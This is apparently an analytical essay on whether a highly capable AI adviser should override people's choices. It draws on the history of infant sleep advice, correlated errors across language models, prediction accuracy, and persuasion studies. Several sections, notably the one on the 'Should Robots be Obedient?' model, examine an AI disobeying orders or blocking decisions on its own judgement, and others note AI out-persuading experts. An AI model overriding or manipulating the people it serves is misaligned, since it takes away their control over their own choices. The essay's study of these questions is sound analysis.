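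Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, suggests that central decisions are more exposed to shared error. Setting aside differences in taste, a majority that imposes its view benefits everyone if it is well informed, but leads everyone to do the wrong thing if it is misinformed. Glaeser also thinks it costs less to mislead a few officials than millions of consumers. He cites as evidence the $209 million that the American health sector spent on lobbying in 2000, compared with the $2.96 billion that one drug company, Pfizer, later spent on advertising in a single year. He concedes that total spending does not show how much it costs to change one more mind. A single adviser would be an even more tempting target than a legislature, because anyone who corrupted it would reach all its users at once.

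An adviser can spread an error without overriding anyone. Suppose it wrongly warns a million women against opening restaurants and 70% of them believe it. It has then prevented 700,000 good restaurants. The other 300,000 women open theirs, and their success is evidence that the warning was wrong. If the adviser had instead blocked all million women's payments, none of the restaurants would have opened to provide that evidence.

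### The advice to lay babies on their fronts

For decades, doctors and writers of baby books gave millions of parents the same mistaken advice about how babies should sleep, and very few people noticed the harm. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 40 studies of how babies slept and 83 books and pamphlets that told British parents how to put babies to bed. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexpected death of a baby for which investigators can find no cause.

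In the early twentieth century, people blamed such deaths on mothers, often drunk, who had rolled onto their babies in bed. By the 1940s, post-mortem examinations had shown that this was rare. In 1944 a New York pathologist named Abramson noticed that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. Similar reports came from Britain and Australia, and a health campaign told parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts.

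The campaign did not last. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and measured the air they were breathing. The oxygen fell only under a rubber sheet, and the babies moved when something obstructed their breathing. Woolley also complained that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. Other researchers suggested that the cause was infection, inhaled vomit or a reaction to milk instead.

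The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in the 1955 edition of his *Baby and Child Care* and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. He later argued that a baby on his back was more likely to choke if he vomited, and might flatten one side of his head by always turning it the same way. Other authors repeated these arguments or claimed that front sleeping eased wind and coughing. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* reports that Spock's book sold about 50 million copies between the 1950s and the 1990s, and that more than 100,000 babies died of SIDS in the same period.

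Some authors disagreed. One warned in 1966 that front sleeping was an "American fashion" and that the danger of suffocation was too great to justify it. But many books kept recommending it until 1988, and books did not consistently recommend back sleeping until 1995.

By then the evidence was 25 years old. Researchers had compared babies who died of SIDS with healthy babies from the same area, first in London and then in Northern Ireland. Gilbert and colleagues combined the two studies, which were available by 1970, and found that the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. They estimate that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

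The estimate assumes that doctors would have acted on two studies, and the evidence in 1970 was still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 7.47. When Gilbert and colleagues compared front sleeping with all other positions combined, the difference was not statistically significant until 1986. The *Clinical Evidence Handbook* adds that SIDS had begun to decline in some countries before their national campaigns, so the new advice may not explain the whole fall. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports, though, that SIDS declined sharply in the United States in the late 1990s, following the recommendation to put babies on their backs.

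The advice also made its own harm harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk, so while doctors recommended front sleeping, many of the safest babies slept that way. Front sleeping appeared to multiply the odds of SIDS by 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed, and by 6.91 in studies from after. Gilbert and colleagues call the probable cause a "healthy adopter" effect.

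Medical advice can change how dangerous a practice appears by changing which families follow it. Suppose that sleeping on the front makes any baby four times as likely to die. Half of all families are low-risk, with 1 death per 1,000 babies who sleep on their backs, and half are high-risk, with 4 per 1,000. While doctors recommend front sleeping, 80% of low-risk families and 40% of high-risk families practise it. Front sleepers then have 8 deaths per 1,000 and back sleepers 3.25, so front sleeping appears only 2.5 times as dangerous. After the advice changes, 20% of low-risk families and 60% of high-risk families still put their babies to sleep on their fronts. Front sleepers now have 13 deaths per 1,000 and back sleepers 2, so the apparent ratio rises to 6.5 even though the true ratio is still four.

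A superintelligent adviser would surely have combined the two studies in 1970. But those studies existed only because parents were doing different things. In the London study, 11% of the healthy babies slept on their fronts, compared with 4% in Northern Ireland and 72% in an American study from 1978–79. In a small Hong Kong study, almost all the healthy babies still slept on their backs in 1987. If every parent had followed the advice, no comparison of this kind could have revealed the danger.

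The corrected advice also had a shared side effect. In Finland, more babies developed flattened heads as back sleeping spread, according to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*. Spock had been right about that risk, but it was far less serious than the one he overlooked.

### Second opinions from other models

Several advisers from different companies could check one another's work, provided they did not all fail on the same cases, but current language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with results for 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard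 with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If this continues as models improve, a second adviser will make fewer mistakes but will be less likely to catch the first adviser's.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges these measurements, arguing that agreement can be judged excessive only against a baseline for how much to expect. Suppose half of the questions are hard, and two models always get the easy ones right but each have an independent 50% chance on the hard ones. Each model is wrong 25% of the time, so a baseline that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions. They are actually both wrong on 12.5%, even though neither influences the other. When Jo and colleagues allowed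 for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer, much of the excess agreement on the same leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

They also found that this correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not appear correlated, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The correlation appeared once they added models from other companies. As with the sleeping babies, shared errors are hardest to measure when nobody in the sample does anything different.

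The choice of baseline matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less to someone who wants a second opinion. The woman needs to know how often the second adviser is right when the first is wrong. If both underrate her restaurant, the second opinion is useless to her, whether they made the same mistake because restaurants are hard to judge or because they learned from the same faulty data.

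Spiro tested forecasts, which are closer to an adviser's work. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated probabilities for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The formula for the variance of an average applies here too, with N as the number of models. Averaging three models whose errors correlate at 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 53% for three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.2.

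Some of that correlation comes from outcomes nobody could have foreseen. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome makes both wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The 0.77 figure therefore overstates how many flaws the models share.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared, and found none. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters' biases followed a pattern across topics similar to the models', with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned their biases from people. That comparison covers only five topics. If it holds up, replacing human judgement with a model may preserve an old shared error instead of creating a new one.

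Companies might be able to choose advisers that fail together less often. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models whose answers shared fewer patterns also shared fewer mistakes on ten separate tests, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The link was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216. An index of shared failure, where zero is the level expected by chance, fell from 0.167 in the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 in the most different fifth, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance.

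Training several models does not help if the training data lack the relevant cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. If each of five training runs has an independent 20% chance of misjudging someone, all five will do so only 0.03% of the time. But suppose that one person in 1,000 belongs to a group whose lives go unusually well in kitchens, and the training data cover 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on them may make the same mistake. With data on 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%.

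Combining many judgements in one system can also work well. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates hired slightly better people than firms that used their own estimates. Firms that shared a single estimate did somewhat worse than both. The simulations assumed that the original estimates had independent errors. An adviser that combines people's judgements would also need a continuing supply of separate ones, and people who have relied on it for years may no longer form their own.

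### Precautions and what they cost

Developers could introduce a new override rule in stages. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rule is sound and each person gains 10 units a year, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw and each person loses 60. Introducing it everywhere at once would gain each person an average of 9 − 6 = 3 units a year, or 30 units over ten years if a flaw would go unnoticed for that long.

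Suppose that developers try the rule on 1% of people for a year, find out whether it is flawed, and extend it to everyone only if it is sound. The average gain over ten years is then about 81 units. Delaying the rule for the other 99% loses each of them about 9 units on average. The trial is worth this loss if a flaw would otherwise last ten years. If people would notice the flaw within a year anyway, introducing the rule everywhere immediately gains 84 units on average, so the trial does more harm than good. The two plans have the same average gain when a flaw would go unnoticed for about a year and a half.

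Delaying good advice can cause many deaths. If the 10,000 avoidable British deaths from SIDS were spread evenly over about twenty years, each year of delay killed about 500 babies. A rule requiring a year's trial of all new advice might have stopped the advice in the 1950s to put babies to sleep on their fronts. But the same rule would have delayed the correction by a year, and about 500 more babies would have died. Caution should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is and how reversible the change is, not just on whether the advice is new.

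Comparison groups cause less delay, because most people get the new rule immediately. The adviser would still warn people in the comparison group but would let their choices stand. The groups compared could each be a tiny fraction of a billion people. If a shared error raised the proportion of people whose lives went badly from 10% to 11%, a comparison with about 15,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the error raised a risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, each group would need about 23,500 people for the same chance of detection.

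The adviser should choose the comparison group at random, as Levitt did with a coin toss. If it used the people who had opted out instead, the healthy adopter effect could hide or exaggerate an error.

In the restaurant example, with p at 0.8 and no loss of autonomy counted, each woman in the comparison group loses 20 units on average because the adviser does not block her, or 300,000 units for 15,000 women. But if the true p is 0.3 and a shared error has raised it to 0.8, each block loses 30 units on average instead of saving 20. Even if the chance of such an error is only 1%, the comparison group is worth having once the adviser would otherwise block more than a million women. The women in the group also have little reason to complain, because the adviser warned them and then did what they asked.

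A comparison group lives in the same society as everyone else. If the adviser's rule closes most of a town's restaurants, or leaves most people unable to manage their own money, the group will suffer too, and the comparison will miss the harm. Comparing separate towns or countries with different rules would reveal more, but people in the places that wait would go without any help the rule provides. Some harms would also take decades to appear. A comparison could not show how relying on the adviser since childhood affects people until a generation had already grown up doing so.

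## How more accurate predictions change the balance

The forecast of 0.8 for the restaurant is unusually high, because most choices people make in a day are not mistakes. An adviser that checks every choice has to find a few bad ones among many good ones, so even a low error rate can do a lot of harm.

### From accuracy to p

Suppose that 1% of choices are serious mistakes, and that the adviser's test correctly classifies 95% of mistakes and 95% of good choices. Of a billion choices, 10 million are mistakes, and the test flags 9.5 million of them. It also flags 5% of the 990 million good choices, or 49.5 million. Only 9.5 million of the 59 million flagged choices are mistakes, so p for a flagged choice is about 0.16.

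| How often the test is right | Mistakes flagged | Good choices flagged | p for a flagged choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 million | 49.5 million | 0.16 |
| 99% | 9.9 million | 9.9 million | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 9.99 million | 0.99 million | 0.91 |

In the restaurant case, the threshold for overriding is 0.6, or 0.7 with an autonomy cost of 10. If the same costs apply here, neither the 95% nor the 99% test justifies any overrides. An adviser that acted on the 95% test would wrong five people for each one it helped. The test would have to be right about 99.3% of the time to reach 0.6, and about 99.6% to reach 0.7.

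The result depends heavily on how common mistakes are. If 10% of choices were serious mistakes, the 95% test would give a p of 0.68. A test that is good enough for business loans could therefore be useless for everyday shopping. Accuracy figures are also hard to interpret on their own for this reason. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports that language models classified people's life satisfaction with about 93.5% accuracy. If 90% of the people in such a test were satisfied, a program that labelled everyone "satisfied" would be 90% accurate.

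False alarms matter more than missed mistakes when mistakes are rare. A stricter test might catch only half of the mistakes but flag 0.1% of the good choices. It would find 5 million mistakes and raise 990,000 false alarms, which gives a p of 0.83. An adviser can therefore reach the threshold before it is very accurate overall, as long as it leaves many mistakes uncorrected.

If the adviser is calibrated, its p already accounts for how common mistakes are. Greater accuracy then lets it give more choices a p close to 0 or 1.

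### How well anyone can predict a life today

Researchers are still far from predicting most of what matters in people's lives with 99% accuracy. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, hundreds of researchers used surveys from a child's birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best entries did only slightly better than a formula with four variables.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. It scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. The median score was 0.03, which means the typical error was about 1.5% smaller than from guessing the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height (0.62) and household income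 (0.53). But the median gain in R² over a formula with a single variable was only 0.01. The models predicted six years ahead using data from 2,121 families, so richer records might support better predictions.

The Netherlands has such records. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. Some of their models learned from official registers covering almost six million people. Of the people the best of these models predicted would have a child, 55% did, compared with 15% of everyone in the registers. A p of 0.55 would be below even the lower threshold for the restaurant.

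The best model based on a survey did better. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 91% did, compared with 22% of everyone surveyed, though the test covered only 395 people. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, which the registers didn't record. A simple formula based on these stated intentions did at least as well as 62% of the models. Asking people about their plans was more useful for prediction than decades of official records, which fits Mill's view that people know their own circumstances best.

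An adviser also has to predict welfare. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gave four language models the survey profiles of people in 64 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life. On a ten-point scale, the models' predictions differed from people's own ratings by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression. The models' errors were largest for the least satisfied people, whom an adviser would most want to help.

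In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested six newer models on 93,901 people. The models correctly predicted that richer people are more satisfied on average and that satisfaction varies more among poorer people. However, they understated the spread of satisfaction among people with similar incomes by 24% to 60%, and often misjudged how many people were very dissatisfied. Ordinary regression also narrows the spread, because a best guess stays close to the average when the evidence is weak. A narrow spread is not an error in itself, but an adviser would be wrong to treat a guess near the average as detailed knowledge of one person.

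Some researchers build "digital twins", which are language models given one person's past answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was 0.20. If the answers follow a bell curve, comparing two people's twins at that correlation would correctly identify which person gave the higher answer about 56% of the time. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

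Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results with twins built from a long-running German survey. Their best correlation was 0.59, enough to tell which of two people gave the higher answer about 70% of the time. They tested the twins on other questions from the same survey, which is probably easier than predicting behaviour in new studies. Supplying more of a person's answers improved the twins, but each addition helped less than the one before.

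A model can have a good average score but little insight into individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality prediction, found that models with low average errors often made predictions close to what they would have guessed about anyone. People also don't perfectly reproduce their own earlier answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), digital twins were 71.7% accurate. This was 87.7% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again, which implies that people's own accuracy was about 82%.

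These studies predict how people will answer or what will happen to them, but the adviser needs to know what difference a choice would make. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that prediction alone can be a poor guide to the effects of hypothetical actions. To judge the restaurant, the adviser has to forecast the woman's life with it and without it, then subtract one from the other. If each forecast of her satisfaction is typically off by 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference will typically be off by about 2.1 points. Errors that affect both forecasts equally would cancel out. Nobody can check the difference directly, because only one of the two lives will happen.

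### Data, models and chance

How much a superintelligence could improve on these results depends on why they are poor. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study behind the Fragile Families Challenge. They wanted to know why the best prediction of the children's school grades had an R² of only 0.19. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

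total error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data turn out differently. Learning error arises when a model gets the average for such a group wrong. Suppose two children have identical records, and one later has a grade average of 2 and the other 4. The best possible prediction for both is 3, which gives an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, so 1 is irreducible and 0.25 is learning error.

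The case of a boy given the pseudonym Charles shows where irreducible error can come from. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. In the term that counted, he had moved his online schooling from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it.

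"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the data available. An adviser that handled the family's affairs every day might notice Charles moving to the basement and revise its forecast. Better data could remove some of this error, but not the part that comes from chance.

Sivak and colleagues estimated one part of that chance for births. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and the randomness of human reproduction determined who had a child. They scored predictions by F1, which is 1 when a model identifies all the future parents and nobody else. Even with full knowledge of the first three factors, the best possible score for the register data was 0.88 to 0.96, depending on how many births result from failed contraception, while the best real model scored 0.59.

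Sivak and colleagues therefore attribute most of the shortfall to something other than the chances they simulated. The algorithms do not seem to be the main problem, because very different methods got similar scores. Data on more people would not help much either, since the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000. Missing information is a likelier cause. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68. Other kinds of chance, such as losing a job or meeting a partner, may also explain part of the shortfall.

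The choice of model matters more when predicting life satisfaction, because regression did better than the language models. But unlike the language models, the regression was fitted to other people's actual ratings.

A superintelligent adviser would have better data and models, but some outcomes would still depend on chance. If the restaurant's survival depends on whether the road outside floods, the best possible forecast may be 0.8. More knowledge makes p more reliable, but it does not always move p closer to 0 or 1.

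### A robot that obeys less as it learns

The off-switch game suggested that a machine has less reason to defer to a person as it learns more about them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied how this happens over many decisions. In the paper's model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, though rarely when much is at stake. The robot works out what she wants from all her orders so far, then takes the action that seems best for her, whether or not she ordered it.

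If a robot has a sound model of the person it serves, acting on its best estimate of what is best for her is never worse on average than always obeying her. Early on it mostly obeys, because it knows little about her beyond her orders. As it learns more, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If she gives the best order 70% of the time, its rate of obedience falls towards 70%.

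A robot can do much worse if its model lacks something that the person it serves cares about. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still did as well as possible in the end.

Suppose the adviser assumes that people care only about money and free time, and want more of both. The woman's office job gives her more of each than the restaurant would. The restaurant is therefore the worse choice however the two are weighted, and the adviser will conclude that she is making a mistake no matter how often she asks for it. If its model also included pride in one's work, the adviser would infer from the same request that she values pride highly.

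Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a gap of this kind in current language models. All four that they tested gave too little weight to how much freedom people felt they had over their lives, which was strongly associated with satisfaction in the survey. If feeling free makes people more satisfied, which the survey does not prove, an adviser with the same gap would underestimate what people lose when it overrides them.

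Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. A complete model should explain nearly all of them. If many orders remain unexplained, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this helped the robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. Similarly, an adviser that finds many people's choices baffling should consider that its model may be incomplete before concluding that those people are mistaken.

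"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until robots have better models of what people want. It is hard to know when the models are good enough, because a robot whose model leaves out something people care about can still be very sure of its estimates.

### The largest gains are overstated

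An adviser that is allowed to override people will do so in the cases where it expects to do the most good. These are also the cases where it is most likely to have overestimated the gain. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. It occurs even if the adviser's estimates are right on average.

Suppose that overriding a certain kind of choice has an average gain of −20 units, so it usually does harm. The true gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the adviser's estimates contain random errors with the same standard deviation. If the adviser overrides whenever its estimate is above zero, it will override about 24% of these choices. Its estimated gains from those overrides will average about 17 units, but the true gains will average about −2.

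The adviser can correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the average for choices of that kind:

corrected gain = −20 + w × (estimate + 20).

Here w, the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between choices, is 20² / (20² + 20²), or one half. An estimated gain of 10 becomes an expected gain of −5, so the adviser should let the choice stand. It should override only when its estimate is above 20, which happens for about 8% of choices, and the true gain from those overrides averages about 6 units. If the standard deviation of the errors fell to 5, w would rise to 0.94, and any estimate above about 1 would be enough to justify overriding.

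A calibrated p already includes this correction for the probability of a mistake. But the adviser also has to estimate C_I and C_D, and when it overrides someone because C_D looks exceptionally large, it has probably overestimated C_D.

Cantrell and colleagues had to avoid a similar bias, which statisticians call the "winner's curse". The model that scores best among thousands does so partly by luck, so its score exaggerates how well it will do on new cases. They therefore used one part of the data to choose the model and another to score it. Developers could test an override rule in the same way, on people whose records they didn't use to choose it. That works only if they know what happens to such people when nobody overrides them.

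### Errors that overriding hides

An adviser that overrides people loses this information, and the loss affects some of its errors more than others. Suppose there are many kinds of business plan, and half the plans of each kind fail. The adviser starts with ten past cases of each kind and blocks any kind whose chance of failure it estimates to be above 0.6. About 17% of the kinds happen to have seven or more failures among their ten past cases, so the adviser wrongly blocks them.

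For another 17% of kinds, three or fewer of the ten cases failed, and the adviser is too optimistic. It lets people go ahead with these plans, so it sees more of them fail and corrects its estimates. It gets no new cases for the kinds it blocks, so eventually nearly all its remaining errors exaggerate the risk, although it began with equally many in each direction. A run of failures may also push its estimates for some other kinds above 0.6, and it will then block those too.

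The adviser's record would still look excellent. Auditors can check its forecasts only for the plans it allowed, and those forecasts would prove accurate. They would have no results to test a forecast of 0.8 against, so the adviser could be badly wrong about the plans it overrides and still be well calibrated on the ones they can check.

A more accurate adviser would start with fewer errors, but it would still keep any errors that led it to block people. Milli and colleagues propose a trial period that avoids this problem at the start, because the robot obeys while its model is being tested. Randomly chosen comparison groups can reveal such errors later.

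### Good advice leaves less to override

Greater accuracy also makes warnings more useful. Consider the billion choices again, with a C_I of 60, a C_D of 40 and an autonomy cost of 10. Suppose a warning persuades 80% of the people who are making a mistake and 20% of those who are not.

| How often the test is right | Gain from blocking every flagged choice | Gain from warning people and deferring |
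|---|---|---|
| 95% | −3,180 million | −290 million |
| 99% | −396 million | 198 million |
| 99.9% | 230 million | 308 million |

In every row, warning people does better than blocking them. But with the 95% test, even warnings do harm, because they put almost 10 million people off good choices. In practice, people would probably learn to ignore warnings that were wrong five times out of six.

With the 99.9% test, the adviser could also warn everyone it flags and then block those who persist. This would add only about 4.5 million units to the 308 million. Most of the mistaken people would already have withdrawn after the warning, so p would be 0.72 among those who persist, barely above the threshold of 0.7.

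The result depends on how people respond to warnings. If a warning persuaded only 30% of the mistaken people, blocking those who persisted would add 154 million units. Some evidence suggests that people evaluate advice before accepting it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. This is encouraging for an adviser with good reasons, but it does not show that people can recognise a good forecast about their own lives.

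### Who still disagrees

Good advice also changes why people disagree with the adviser. Suppose it thinks 100 women are making a mistake, and 70 of them have a fact wrong, such as the rent or the number of likely customers. If it corrects 60 of these and persuades none of the others, 40 women still disagree, and only 10 of them have a fact wrong. The other 30 may have different values, know something the adviser doesn't, or be acting against their own judgement.

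If a woman accepts the whole forecast and still prefers four years in the kitchen to a comfortable retirement, a better forecast won't settle the disagreement. Many of the students in the study by Benjamin and colleagues would likewise have chosen a practical career that they expected to make them less happy. Someone else may disagree because she knows something the adviser doesn't, such as that her sister will lend her money if the restaurant struggles. As the adviser learns more, it will encounter fewer disagreements caused by missing information, but just as many about values.

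The case for overriding is strong when a person acts from weakness of will, because their own judgement agrees with the adviser's. A gambler, for example, may believe the adviser about the odds, want to stop, and still place another bet.

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for conflicts of this kind, such as when a student wants to learn a subject but has a chatbot do her homework. It infers people's motives from several days of computer use. In a trial with 12 people, an AI agent guided by these inferences was significantly better at addressing their underlying needs.

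In a separate evaluation, people rated the system's inferences as much deeper than those of an existing method but slightly less accurate on average (1.30 compared with 1.72), though Zhao and colleagues do not consider this a sacrifice of accuracy. A deep explanation of someone's behaviour can still be wrong, and an adviser could explain almost any disagreement about values as weakness of will.

The adviser can reduce this risk by asking people in advance. If the gambler says while calm that he wants it to block his bets, the adviser is following his instructions when it does so. If he says he enjoys gambling and accepts the losses, the adviser has much less reason to treat his next bet as a lapse. Some people with an addiction deny it even when calm, so asking does not settle every case.

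### Advice that works on everyone

Advice leaves the decision with the woman only if she can resist it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with groups including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

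People may be harder to persuade about their life savings than about a donation, and the experiments covered only written conversations. But a superintelligent adviser would presumably be more persuasive than the systems in the study, and it would have far more information about the woman than those systems had about the participants.

Advice can be less useful when the adviser is very persuasive. Suppose 100 women have plans with a p of 0.8, and the adviser persuades 95% of them to withdraw, whether or not they are mistaken. It saves 76 women from a mistake and talks 19 out of a good restaurant, for a gain of 76 × 40 − 19 × 60 = 1,900 units. A milder warning that persuades 80% of the mistaken women and 20% of the others gains 64 × 40 − 4 × 60 = 2,320 units. It does more good because the women's own judgement still affects the result.

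In the first case, the adviser also learns nothing from a woman's decision to persist, because four of the five who persist are mistaken and their p is still 0.8. Almost everyone complies, so hardly any restaurants open that could show the adviser was wrong. Its advice has nearly the same effect as a block, although each woman appears to have decided for herself.

Developers should therefore judge an adviser by how much more often it persuades people who are mistaken than people who are right, rather than by how many people follow its advice. They could also test whether it can argue just as successfully for the opposite choice. If it could have talked the woman into the restaurant as easily as out of it, her agreement is poor evidence that its advice was right.

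Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from rapidly supplying more information. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. An adviser could accept similar limits by giving the woman its forecast and main reasons, at a length she can check, and then stopping. The drawback is that it would probably also be less persuasive when she is mistaken.

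### Perfect prediction

Suppose that the adviser can foresee exactly how the woman's life would go with the restaurant and without it. If there is no doubt about what makes a life go well, p is always 0 or 1. The adviser never blocks a good choice, so C_I no longer matters. The rule for overriding reduces to

C_D > A.

With a C_D of 40 and an autonomy cost of 10, the adviser should block the choice of a bad restaurant. More accurate predictions remove some of the reasons for deferring, but others do not depend on uncertainty about the future.

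| Reason to defer | With perfect foresight |
|---|---|
| The forecast may be wrong | Disappears |
| She knows facts that the adviser does not | Disappears |
| The adviser may learn more by waiting | Disappears |
| Other people can learn from her experience | Disappears if the adviser tells them what it foresees |
| One error could affect billions of people | Disappears for forecasts, but not for a mistaken view of welfare |
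| Theories of welfare disagree about her choice | Remains |
| She loses something by being overridden | Remains |
| People need practice in making decisions | Remains |
| She has authority over her own life | Remains, if people have such authority at all |

Disagreement about welfare also makes C_I matter again, because this disagreement can keep p far from both 0 and 1 even when the adviser foresees every fact about her future.

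Perfect foresight may be impossible if some events are truly random. Even the best possible adviser would then know only the correct probabilities and would still block some good plans, so C_I would matter for that reason too.

People also couldn't directly confirm that the adviser's foresight was perfect, since an adviser whose model lacked some feature could claim perfect foresight just as confidently. They would have to judge the adviser by its record, which would be incomplete wherever it had overridden someone. Even if a perfect adviser could rule out its own error, the people deciding whether to let it override them would still have to consider that it might be wrong.

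With perfect foresight, the adviser would also know how the woman would respond if it explained everything. If she would agree to the block, it loses almost nothing by asking her first. If she would believe the forecast and still refuse, she is not mistaken about the facts, and the adviser could justify blocking her only by appealing to her weakness of will or to its own view of what is good for her. It would have a good reason to act without asking only when there was no time to explain, as when a man is already lifting a glass of antifreeze to his lips.
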